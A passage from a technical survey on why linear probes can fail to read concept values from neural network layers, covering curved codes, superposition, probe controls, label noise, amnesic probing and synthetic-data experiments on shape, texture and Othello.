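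Residual connections don't guarantee that later layers preserve a value. Doimo (2022), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, studied ResNet152, which has these connections throughout, and found that its early layers remove patterns that don't help with classification. By layer 34 the activations form a single dense region. Separate regions for animals and objects appear at layer 97, and regions for the final classes appear around layer 140. Values can still be linearly separable within a single dense region, so these findings don't establish which values a probe would miss.

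If the network discarded a value, the value should be separable at an earlier layer or earlier in training. In a small digit network, Hui and colleagues found the most collapse in the last hidden layer and the least in the first, though they call the experiment preliminary. Yang and colleagues saw ten clusters form early in training and later collapse into five. A value that the network never learned should show no such early peak in separability.

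### Values on a circle or a curve

A layer can also encode a value in a form that no hyperplane can separate. The value may be a combination of two features, as in XOR, or lie on a curve. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

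A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so it can separate a group of days arranged in order around the circle only if they are consecutive. There are 42 such groups. Adding the two labellings that put all seven days in one class gives 44 separable labellings out of a possible 128, which matches Cover's formula for seven points in a plane. A probe for "weekend" can therefore succeed, while a probe for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" must make mistakes. Odd and even digits alternate around a circle, so the best line classifies only six of the ten correctly. If θ is a digit's angle, cos 5θ is 1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones, so a network that computes it as an additional coordinate makes the two separable.

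Each individual day is still a linearly separable point on the circle, as Vompa (2026) notes in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. A seven-way probe can identify the right day as long as the activation shifts by less than half the angle to the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these angles in Llama-3.1-8B and found neighbouring days 44 to 60 degrees apart, which allows a shift of at least 22 degrees. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

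Gupta and colleagues also question whether the circle is a continuous code. They moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2, and the model's output changed little near each day but quickly between days. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text, the activations clustered around the seven days, and the spaces between them were empty. This conflicts with the claim in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the circles respect a continuous notion of time. Gupta and colleagues found that 99.8% of the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving the activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the model's predicted hour, while a push of the same size outside the plane shifted it by one to two hours.

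Values arranged in a circle can mix when there are many of them. With 40 evenly spaced values, the number of orientations in dSprites, each point lies about 8% of the radius from the boundary with its neighbour, so a scatter of 5% of the radius would leave a 40-way probe about 88% accurate. A yes/no probe for a single value must place its boundary between that value and the line joining its two neighbours, which leaves a margin of only 0.6% of the radius on each side. With the same scatter, it would do little better than always answering no.

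This explanation calls for caution in late layers, for two reasons. The output layer is linear, so if the network has to output a value, its last layer can't encode that value only along a curve that a linear probe can't read. The curve may also result from how the researcher defined the concept. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes had trouble reading the colour of a piece, but did better when researchers labelled each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move.

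A small nonlinear probe can show whether a layer encodes a value along a curve or has discarded it. If the value is still there, the nonlinear probe should do much better than a linear probe on the same layer. This test needs a check that the probe isn't learning the task itself, such as running the same probe on an untrained network.

### Interference from other features

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular and reading one picks up part of the others. Suppose that feature 1 has strength x₁, which is 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. At the same time, k other features are active with strengths xⱼ of +1 or −1, and every feature has its own random direction aⱼ of length 1. The activations are the sum h = x₁a₁ + Σ xⱼaⱼ. The simplest way to read feature 1 is to project h onto its direction:

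a₁·h = x₁ + Σ xⱼ(a₁·aⱼ).

The second term is interference. The d coordinates of a random direction have squares that add up to 1, so each has an average square of 1/d. The same is true of its projection on a₁. Each active feature therefore adds a variance of 1/d, and k independent ones give noise with standard deviation

√(k/d).

The two values of x₁ are 1 apart, so Δ = √(d/k) and the accuracy is about Φ(½√(d/k)). With k = 50, this comes to about 99% at d = 1,000 and 76% at d = 100.

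By this estimate, interference is a weak explanation for mixed values in large models. At d = 4,096, with 50 other active features, the error rate is about three in a million. Accuracy would fall to 90% only with roughly 620 equally strong features. Interference affects faint values more. If a value is a fifth as strong as the other features, 50 of them reduce accuracy to 82%.

A trained probe can do better than this simple projection because it doesn't have to point along the feature's own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with two overlapping features, "cat" and "happy". If "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" lies 60 degrees away at (0.5, 0.866), projecting onto the "cat" direction also picks up half of "happy". The probe (1, −0.577) removes this interference by giving 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy".

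This works only while there are directions left to use. A probe in d dimensions can be perpendicular to at most d − 1 independent directions, and a network may have a much larger pool of m features that become active on different inputs. For random directions and m greater than d, the best linear probe raises Δ² from d/k to about

(d/k) / (1 − d/m).

In the example with d = 100 and k = 50, accuracy rises from 76% to about 84% if the pool has 200 features, but only to 77% if it has 1,000. If only the same 50 features are ever active, a probe can cancel them all.

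Requiring every feature to be readable on every possible input is much harder than reading one feature on typical inputs. Garg and colleagues prove that it takes a number of dimensions that grows roughly as k². The reason is that on some input, all the small overlaps push the same way and their sum grows as k. On a typical input they partly cancel and grow as √k, so Vompa finds that a number proportional to k·log m is enough. His formula for the simple projection, without other noise, is

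d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ),

where ε is the largest acceptable error in a reading and δ is the chance that any reading exceeds it. For 50 active features out of 100,000, with ε = ½ and δ = 1%, this gives about 6,700 dimensions. It is a sufficient number, so fewer may do.

Nonlinear methods can in principle recover every feature exactly on every input with about k·log(m/k) dimensions, by searching for the smallest set of features that adds up to the activations. Adding a constant and an activation function to a linear probe isn't enough, because Garg and colleagues show that this hardly changes the number of dimensions required. Vompa replaced one layer's activations in the language model Qwen3-4B with sums of a few learned directions, and compared ways of choosing these directions. Choosing them all in one step raised the model's loss by 0.100, while choosing them one at a time, and subtracting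 each from the activations before looking for the next, raised it by 0.041. Another iterative method did about as well as the single step with four rounds of correction (0.098) and worse with eight or sixteen. Vompa didn't measure how accurately any concept could be read from the activations, and he calls the link between his theory and language models speculative.

Real features don't have random directions either. Vompa cites work showing that features that occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can share a direction and make each other easier to read. A better test of interference is to keep the concept the same and activate more unrelated features, for example by using a sentence that covers five topics instead of one. If superposition causes the mixing, probe accuracy should fall as more of these features become active.

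### Preparing the next token

A language model can use a token's vectors from earlier layers when it processes later words, but it uses the last layer's vector only to predict the next token. Information about the sentence that doesn't affect the next token is therefore useless in the last layer.

Keeping irrelevant content in the last layer can also do harm. The image classifier above had 503 directions that didn't affect its output, but Llama-3.1-8B has no large spare region like that. Its last layer has 4,096 numbers for about 128,000 possible tokens, so a change in almost any direction alters the relative probabilities of some of them. At most 4,097 points can be affinely independent in 4,096 dimensions, so the tokens can't all have affinely independent means, and the guarantee that any group of output classes is separable doesn't carry over.

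Later layers can make a value hard to read without erasing it, by adding other information along the same direction. Suppose that at a middle layer two values lie 1 unit apart with a scatter of 0.25, which gives Δ = 4 and an accuracy of 98%. If later layers add information about the next token that varies by 0.5 along that direction, independently of the value, the scatter grows to √(0.25² + 0.5²) = 0.56 and the accuracy falls to 81%. A probe can recover some of the lost accuracy if it can read the added information elsewhere in the vector and subtract it.

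Doimo found a comparable pattern in Image GPT, a generative model trained to predict images pixel by pixel, without class labels. Images of the same class were near neighbours in the middle of the network, whereas in the classifiers he studied the class structure was clearest close to the output. This result concerns near neighbours rather than linear separability, but it fits a network whose last layers return to the details it must predict.

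This explanation can't apply to every value. The next word often depends on sentiment, topic and grammar, so losing them would make the model's predictions worse. Residual connections also carry earlier content forward unless a later block cancels it or adds enough to obscure it. A fall in probe accuracy over the last layers is therefore most plausible for values with little influence on the next word.

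Comparing prompts could test, without retraining the model, whether late layers overwrite information that the next token doesn't need. Gupta and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt that mention days. After questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", the seven days together had 74% of the next-token probability. At the end of sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they had 2%. If late layers do overwrite unneeded information, a late-layer probe should read the answer to the question more accurately than the day mentioned in the sentence, and the difference should be smaller in middle layers. Gupta and colleagues used the prompts to measure how sensitive the model was to changes in its activations, so their results don't settle this.

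### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions for four follow-up experiments. A "wider layer" means retraining the network with more units in that layer. Wei and colleagues proved that mapping the existing activations into a larger space does not change their linear separability if the map is affine and injective. Extra units can help with a curved code because a nonlinear step follows. Wei and colleagues construct pairs of units that together compute an absolute value, which lets a later hyperplane exclude points that were previously mixed in with the target points.

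No single experiment distinguishes all five explanations. For example, a nonlinear probe fails both when the network has discarded a value and when information used to predict the next token has erased it, and probing an earlier layer can help in both cases. Changing the prompt can distinguish these two cases.

| Explanation | Nonlinear probe, same layer | Linear probe, earlier layer | Wider layer, after retraining | Changed training task |
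|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | No better than on an untrained network | No clear peak at any depth | Little change | Value becomes separable once the task requires it |
| Discarded | Fails if the value is gone | Succeeds before the value disappears | Little change while the task ignores the value | Value survives to the end if the output depends on it |
| Circle, curve or combination | Large gain | May fail there too | Can help, if the next nonlinear step straightens the code | Value becomes linear near the output if the output must name it |
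| Superposition | Gains if it can work out which other features are active | Better where fewer features are active | Gains, with Δ growing as √d if the features stay the same | Gains if training makes the value stronger |
| Next-token preparation | Fails if the value is gone, may gain if it is only obscured | Best in the middle layers | May help if the value is only obscured | Value stays readable if the next token depends on it; a new prompt may be enough |

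## Tests of the probe itself

All five explanations depend on the layer profile being right. But a probe can score high on a layer that doesn't represent the concept, or low on one that does, because of the data, the labels or the fit. Most of these errors take little work to check for.

### Perfect fits on training data

When a layer has many dimensions and the inputs are few, Cover's theorem predicts that a hyperplane can fit almost any labels. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens in practice. They tested six sets of labelled text on 28 layers of a language model, and found a hyperplane that made no mistakes on the training inputs for 152 of the 168 combinations. Some of their fits had not converged, but a hyperplane without errors proves separability even when the fit has not converged, so the true number is at least 152.

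For the set called Common, a separating hyperplane was found in 24 of the 28 layers. But when Gao and colleagues compared five methods on six models, none classified more than 76% of the held-out inputs correctly, even at its best layer.

Held-out accuracy can still be too high if a researcher uses the test scores to pick which layer to report. If all 28 layers have a true accuracy of 70% and the test set has 400 inputs, each score has a standard error of 2.3 points, and the highest of 28 independent scores would be about 75% on average. Real layers are tested on the same inputs, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. Gao and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the layer on separate validation data.

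A probe's test accuracy also depends on how the data is divided. If several inputs mention the same person or city, a random split can put some of them in training and others in the test, so the probe may learn facts about the entity instead of the concept. This can lower accuracy, although the usual worry is that it inflates it. On CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements, Gao and colleagues' probe averaged 75% accuracy over all layers and models with a random split, and 79% when they kept all statements about a subject on the same side of the split. They don't explain the difference. One possibility is that CounterFact has true and false statements about the same subject, so a probe that has memorised a subject from a true statement tends to misjudge the false one.

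### Surface cues

A probe may also succeed by using a simple cue that correlates with the concept, such as word choice. One can check for this by training the same probe on an input that contains only the cue. In *What are They Thinking?*, the averaged word vectors at layer 0 were such an input, and probes on them reached 87% for ambition. Probes on the last token's vector reached 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32, so only four or five points clearly exceed what a probe can get from vocabulary.

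The study included two other controls. In the first, the researchers randomised either the labels or the input tokens during training, then tested the probes on the original data. Accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer, and they concluded that the probes had not learned the concepts themselves. This conclusion is too strong, because a probe trained on random labels cannot predict the real ones, whatever its capacity. It would score 50% even if the ordinary probe relied entirely on word choice. The control can reveal experimental mistakes, such as test inputs leaking into training, but not whether the ordinary probe relies on a surface cue.

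In the second, more informative control, the researchers compressed the activations to a few dimensions, so the probe had fewer weights to memorise with. At layer 32 of Llama-3-8B, a probe with 40 weights still reached 84% accuracy, and one with 80 reached 88%, compared with 92% for all 4,096. In the first layer of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a probe with 80 weights reached 74% and one with all 896 reached 69%, a sign that the larger probe was overfitting. Memorisation therefore explains little of the accuracy, though the remaining dimensions could still encode word choice.

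Probes on early layers are especially likely to pick up surface cues. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) studied jealousy in eight language models, along with two of its causes: another person's superiority and how much the area of comparison mattered to the narrator. They wrote each concept's direction as the difference in average activations between the two sides of paired short scenarios, which differed in one of these properties. Accuracy sometimes peaked in very early layers, but directions from those layers did poorly on later ones. They suggest that the early peaks reflect superficial features such as sentence length.

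The probe could plausibly be detecting scenario length instead of the concept, but its failure on a later layer doesn't prove this. An injective affine map between two layers preserves separability but can change the direction that separates the values, so a valid probe trained on the early layer can fail on the later one. A direct test would match the scenarios for length, or check whether length alone predicts the label.

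The accuracy near 100% that Shou and Guan found in later layers should also be interpreted with care. They counted a pair as correct if the scenario with more of the property scored higher than its partner, which is easier than placing each scenario on the right side of a fixed boundary. For two Gaussian clouds with Δ = 2, a fixed boundary gives 84% accuracy, while comparing random pairs gives Φ(Δ/√2) = 92%. Shou and Guan's prompts also asked the model to judge the property as "High" or "Low", and they kept only the pairs it judged correctly. The model's last layers have to separate those two answers just before it responds.

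### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising words. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew the adjective tag, every "dog" in the training and test sentences was labelled an adjective.

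These random tags have no grammatical pattern, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. It can do well on a test word only if that word also appeared in training. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have achieved much more of its score by memorising words.

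Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised the nonlinear probe's selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and hidden units during training, didn't reliably increase selectivity, although many researchers used it to keep probes simple.

The control works only if the random tags are assigned to words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task simply as random labels assigned to inputs. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the labels across the whole dataset and averages ten such runs. If every input is different, what a probe learns from shuffled labels doesn't carry over from training to test, so the control accuracy stays near chance for any probe. Subtracting it from the accuracy on the real labels shows how far the probe is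 above chance, which is useful but doesn't measure memorisation.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* also adapts the idea to numerical values, where accuracy isn't the natural score. Its probe error reduction is

1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task).

If a probe misplaces an object by 5 pixels on average and the control probe misplaces it by 20, the reduction in error is 0.75. A value of 0 means the probe does no better than it does on shuffled labels.

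The best control depends on the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning lets a model recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes at the layers studied outscored the control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

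A surface cue can produce high selectivity, which the survey treats as evidence that the layer genuinely encodes the property. The averaged word vectors at layer 0 predict ambition well and would not predict random labels for whole passages, so their selectivity would be high. Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads a property by prompting the model instead of training a classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although it had been the most selective method in the paper's other tests. The paper argues that success on random tags may not come from the probe alone. The activations contain the word's identity, which determines its random tag.

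### Untrained networks

Another baseline is to train the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The probe's accuracy on that network can't come from anything the network learned. Hewitt and Liang did this for ELMo, but they kept its trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The table gives their results for part-of-speech tags, in percent.

| Activations | Linear probe: real tags | Linear probe: random tags | Nonlinear probe: real tags | Nonlinear probe: random tags |
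|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 97.0 | 88.2 |

A linear probe is only 0.3 points more accurate on the second layer than on the untrained layers, so by accuracy alone, the second layer seems to have gained almost nothing from training. But Hewitt and Liang point out that the second layer's probe is much worse at the random tags, so it can't be relying on word identity to the same extent. They conclude that it must use something the network learned about grammar.

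In the same figures, ELMo's first layer has the higher accuracy, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher in the second. Selectivity can rise simply because a layer makes words harder to identify, even if parts of speech are no easier to separate. Accuracy directly measures how linearly separable the values are in each layer, and by that measure the first layer is slightly better. Selectivity helps to explain how the probe reached its accuracy.

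### Description length and usable information

Accuracy also doesn't measure how many examples a probe needs or how confident its predictions are. Description length reflects both. Suppose two people have the activations for 1,000 inputs, and one has to send the other the labels, half of which are "yes". If they don't use the activations, each label takes one bit, or 1,000 bits in total. They can use fewer bits by sending the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

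At one layer, the probe might need 100 labels before it can encode the rest at 0.3 bits each. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.3 = 370 bits. At another layer, it might need 500 labels to reach the same rate, for a total of 500 + 500 × 0.3 = 650 bits. The final probes could have identical accuracy, but the concept is easier to learn from the layer with the shorter description. Memorising labels helps the probe little, because it has to predict each block of labels before seeing it.

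Usable information measures how much a given type of probe can reduce uncertainty about the value. It equals the entropy of the value minus the probe's lowest achievable average cross-entropy, both in bits. In the example above, it is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits per input. Mutual information can't increase from one layer to the next, but usable information can, because a later layer may put the value in a form that the probe can read more easily. For the four corners of XOR, a linear probe gets 0 bits from the original coordinates and 1 bit after the network adds their product. Without the product, the best linear accuracy is 75%, which is above the 50% expected by chance even though usable information is 0.

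Neither score removes the effect of surface cues. A concept that can be predicted from word choice also has a short description, so both scores still need a baseline from an untrained network or from surface features.

### The wrong token or a poor fit

A probe's accuracy is too low if the probe is given the wrong vector, such as the last token's at layer 0. Averaging all the tokens' vectors avoids this problem in short passages, but in long ones the unrelated words swamp the few relevant ones. *What are They Thinking?* used 50 stories per concept, written by a language model, in which only two of the 32 sentences contained the concept. At layer 13, the last-token probe's output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and then fell again, but the running average of all the vectors didn't show this pattern. Researchers should therefore try more than one token and more than one form of pooling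 before concluding that a value is mixed.

A poorly fitted probe can also miss a concept value. The fitting problem is convex, so if runs from different starting weights end at clearly different losses, training stopped too soon. Stopping after a fixed number of passes through the data can also create a false difference between layers, as in Wei and colleagues' search.

The penalty on large weights also affects a probe's accuracy. Gao and colleagues compared a fixed penalty with one chosen separately for each layer from 100 candidates on validation data. Tuning the penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points over all layers and 3.1 at the best layer. It also reversed the ranking of three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on HateXplain, a set of posts labelled for hate speech. With the fixed penalty, average accuracy fell from 68.7% to 67.7% and 66.3% as the models grew, which would suggest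 that larger models separate hate speech less well. With the tuned penalty, it rose from 70.9% to 73.0% and 74.0%. The larger models have wider layers, which probably made the probe with the fixed penalty overfit more.

### Wrong labels

Even a perfect probe scores below 100% if some of the test labels are wrong. Suppose that a concept has two values and a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random. A probe with true accuracy a agrees with a label in two cases: when both are right, and when both are wrong. The measured accuracy is therefore

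m = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε.

If 10% of the test labels are flipped, a perfect probe scores 90%. A probe that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. Its measured error rate is therefore 14%, almost three times its true error rate of 5%.

Rearranging the formula recovers the true accuracy:

a = (m − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Random flips also flatten a layer profile, since they multiply every difference between layers by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 10%, a true rise of 20 points appears as a rise of 16. The peak stays at the same layer, but small differences are harder to distinguish from chance.

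A researcher can estimate ε, the fraction of wrong labels, by carefully relabeling a random sample by hand. If 40 of 400 labels are wrong, the estimate is 10%, plus or minus about 3 points. A probe with a measured accuracy of 86% could then have a true accuracy anywhere from about 92% to 99%. So the check can show that wrong labels are a serious problem, but it can't give a precise correction.

The formula covers only the test labels. Wrong training labels can also damage the fit, especially when the layer has enough dimensions for the probe to memorise them. This damage lowers the probe's true accuracy, and therefore its measured accuracy.

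Labelling errors are often not random, for example in crowd-sourced labels for bird photographs. For an ordered concept, people are more likely to confuse medium with large than small with large, so the probe's errors will look like mixing between neighbouring values. Consistent mistakes can also raise the probe's score, because it learns to repeat them. *What are They Thinking?* used a prompted language model to assign labels. The researchers refined the prompt until the model's labels matched more than 90% of at least 360 hand-assigned labels, then kept only pairs of passages with opposite labels. If 10% of the remaining labels were wrong at random, a probe could hardly score above 90%, yet the one at layer 32 scored 92%. Either the filtering left fewer than 10% of labels wrong, or the probe partly learned the labelling model's mistakes.

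### Nonlinear probes

When a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one, the layer may contain the value in a form that no hyperplane can separate, or the probe may be computing the value itself. As Hewitt and Liang note, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input. Its accuracy would be the same at every layer, so it would not show what the network had computed.

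In their second task, the probe had to pick the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically, such as the verb for its subject. The linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words scored 79.9% on the untrained layers, 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 84.5% on its second. A probe with a hidden layer scored 86.5%, 92.5% and 89.5%. The hidden layer added 2.8 points on the first trained layer and 5.0 on the second, but 6.6 on the untrained layers, which had no learned grammar. The gains on the trained layers therefore don't by themselves show that those layers store grammar in a nonlinear form.

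A more flexible probe can also make new mistakes. When Hewitt and Liang compared errors on the part-of-speech task, the nonlinear probe was better at telling nouns from adjectives, but it often labelled names such as "Systems" in a company's title as plural. They suspect that it combined two cues, that the word ends in "s" and that it is a name, into a distinction the network had not made.

A nonlinear probe is most useful when the same probe fails on an untrained network and on a control task of similar difficulty. If it succeeds on those too, the result doesn't show whether the network or the probe separated the values.

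### Readable and used

Even an accurate probe with good controls shows only that a value is readable. The network may make no use of it. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests use by removing the value from the activations and measuring how much worse the network performs. To remove a direction w of length 1, one replaces h with

h − (w·h)w,

after which every input has the same score, zero, along w.

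Removing the directions found by one linear classifier is rarely enough, because other directions may also separate the concept's values. Elazar and colleagues trained a classifier, removed its directions from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until the classifiers could no longer separate the values. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the original activations. If removing random directions harms the model's performance as much, the damage from removing the classifiers' directions may have nothing to do with the concept.

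Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the amnesic probing test on BERT, a language model from 2018, and compared it with more precise methods. One of these, mean projection, removes one direction per value, the difference between that value's average activation and the average of all the others. The researchers measured how often BERT predicted the right word, which was 94% of the time before any removal.

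| Property removed | Repeated classifiers: directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Same number of random directions | Mean projection: directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 779 | 9% | 5% | 41 | 79% | 94% |
| Detailed part of speech | 765 | 15% | 5% | 45 | 65% | 94% |
| Broad part of speech | 240 | 73% | 90% | 12 | 87% | 94% |

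For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions found by repeated classifiers, so those results don't show that BERT uses these two properties. If the test used the standard version of BERT, which produces 768 numbers per token, removing more than 760 directions leaves almost no information of any kind. In Elazar and colleagues' original experiment, removing each property did more damage than random removal, so the conclusion can change between runs of the same method.

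Mean projection gave clearer results. Removing any of the three properties reduced accuracy, while a random removal of the same size had almost no effect. LEACE, a method that provably removes all the information about a concept that a linear probe could use, produced the same pattern, with accuracies of 87%, 71% and 90%. Removing a property may also remove other information that varies with it, which could account for some of the drop.

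How accurately a probe can read a property doesn't predict how much the model depends on it. Before removing either property, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could read the broad part of speech with 92% accuracy and the grammatical relation with only 77%. Yet removing the broad part of speech by mean projection lowered the model's performance by 7 points, while removing the grammatical relation lowered it by 15.

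Another way to test whether a model uses a direction is to push its activations along that direction. Shou and Guan included the day of the week in their scenarios as a placebo, since it shouldn't affect jealousy. Pushing the activations along the directions for superiority and personal relevance changed the models' jealousy ratings as expected, while the weekday direction barely changed them. An intervention can also affect a probe more than it affects the model's output, as Harada and Hamada found when they altered neurons that respond to personality traits.

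A network can use a value that a linear probe can't read. For example, a linear probe can't read XOR from its two inputs, but a later layer can compute the product that solves it. A network can also use a value in its middle layers and then discard it. Removing the value from the last layer would then do no harm, but removing it earlier would.

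## Experiments on synthetic data with known concept values

Researchers who generate their own data know every concept value exactly, so wrong labels can't explain a low probe score. They can also make concepts vary independently, so a probe can't predict one concept through its correlation with another. And they can retrain the same network on a different concept without changing the inputs.

### Shape, texture and colour

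Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used two sets of generated images to study what happens to concepts that the training labels leave out. Trifeature, like dSprites, contains every combination of its concept values. It has ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 images of each combination at random positions and tilts. Each image in the Navon set shows a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, where the large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

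They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on one concept at a time. They then fitted linear probes for every concept on the network's last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it. Chance accuracy was 14.3% on Trifeature, where they used seven values per concept, and 4.3% on Navon, where they used 23 letters. For each probe they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty and kept the best, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain low scores.

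Probes could read much of the concept information from untrained networks. On the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights, they classified colour perfectly, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. On Navon images, accuracy exceeded 60% for both shape and texture. Probes on an untrained ResNet-50 also classified colour perfectly, but reached only about 25% accuracy on the Navon letters.

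Training raised the accuracy for the trained concept, unless it was already perfect, and made that concept highly readable at all three layers. Accuracy for the other concepts fell below its level in the untrained network but stayed above chance. These concepts were easiest to read at the last convolutional layer and became harder at each layer after it. In ResNet-50, accuracy also rose for the trained concept and fell for the others.

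This is good evidence that networks discard values. If a network trained on colour had merely failed to learn shape, shape should have been about as readable as in a network with random weights. As predicted, shape was highly readable when the network was trained on the same images with shape as the label.

The decline from layer to layer is weaker evidence, because it also occurred in the untrained network. It likely happens because the layers narrow, and discarding dimensions can make values less separable. AlexNet's last convolutional layer produces 9,216 numbers, but Hermann and Lampinen cut the fully connected layers to 29 units each for Trifeature. The effect of training is therefore the difference between the trained and untrained networks at the same layer. These image experiments used only linear probes, so some of the suppressed values may have survived in a form that a hyperplane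 can't separate.

A network can suppress a concept even when that concept predicts the label. Hermann and Lampinen matched every shape with its own colour, so that either concept was enough to predict the label. After training, colour was almost perfectly readable in AlexNet, but shape was less readable than in the untrained network at two of the three layers. When they matched shape with texture, the network favoured shape. In both cases, the favoured concept was the one that had been easier to read before training.

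In another experiment, they trained a small five-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. They varied how often an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, correctly predicted the label. A hard feature, the XOR of two inputs, had a fixed accuracy of 90%. When the easy feature was right only 80% of the time, the network still relied on it more than on the hard one.

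Linear probes on the last hidden layer could decode the hard feature well only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes did little better, which is evidence against a nonlinear encoding. Before training, probes could already decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, while the hard one was at chance, so the network seems never to have learned the XOR when it relied on the easy feature. It had also lost some information about the XOR's inputs. Probes could still decode a single input with about 80% accuracy, but combining two such readings with independent errors gives the correct XOR only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

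### Strong and faint values

In those experiments the network could ignore a feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, prevented this by training networks to output both an easy and a hard feature. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. A four-layer network predicted both perfectly on held-out data.

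They then measured how strongly the layer before the output represented each feature. Let φ be the activations for one input, measured from their mean, and f the feature's value. They fitted the linear map W that best predicts φ from f and computed

R² = 1 − E‖Wf − φ‖² / E‖φ‖²,

the share of the variation in the activations that the feature accounts for. The easy feature's share was far larger. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one.

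Yet the output layer is linear and made no mistakes, so both features must have been linearly separable in that layer. To see how this can happen, suppose the two values of the easy feature lie 10 units apart and those of the hard feature lie 1 unit apart in a perpendicular direction, with a scatter of 0.1. Two equally common points have a variance of a quarter of the squared distance between them, which is 25 for the easy feature and 0.25 for the hard one. The hard feature accounts for about 1% of the variation, but its Δ is 10, so a linear probe can read it almost without error.

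Such a faint value is easy to miss because a probe needs large weights to read it, and compressing the activations to their main directions can remove it altogether. The same is true of subclasses within a nearly collapsed class.

To find out why the hard feature was weaker, Lampinen and colleagues first trained a network on the hard feature alone and added the easy one later. The gap between the two features narrowed but didn't close. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, each of which leaves different intermediate results in the activations. For example, it can build XOR from "at least one" and "not both", or from "only the first" and "only the second". The gap disappeared when they trained the hard feature first and also counted the variation due to all 16 patterns of the four inputs. Learning order and the variety of ways to compute the hard feature together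 explain the gap in this network.

They found similar biases in image networks and transformers. A feature's frequency in the data and its position in the output sequence also affected the bias, though some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task reversed the usual pattern. The networks could output both features accurately in all these comparisons, so the results concern how prominent a value is and don't show values becoming mixed.

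### Black and white, mine and yours

The board game Othello gives exact labels for a much richer set of concepts. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs that they enclose in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million randomly generated games to predict a legal next move from only the list of squares played. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

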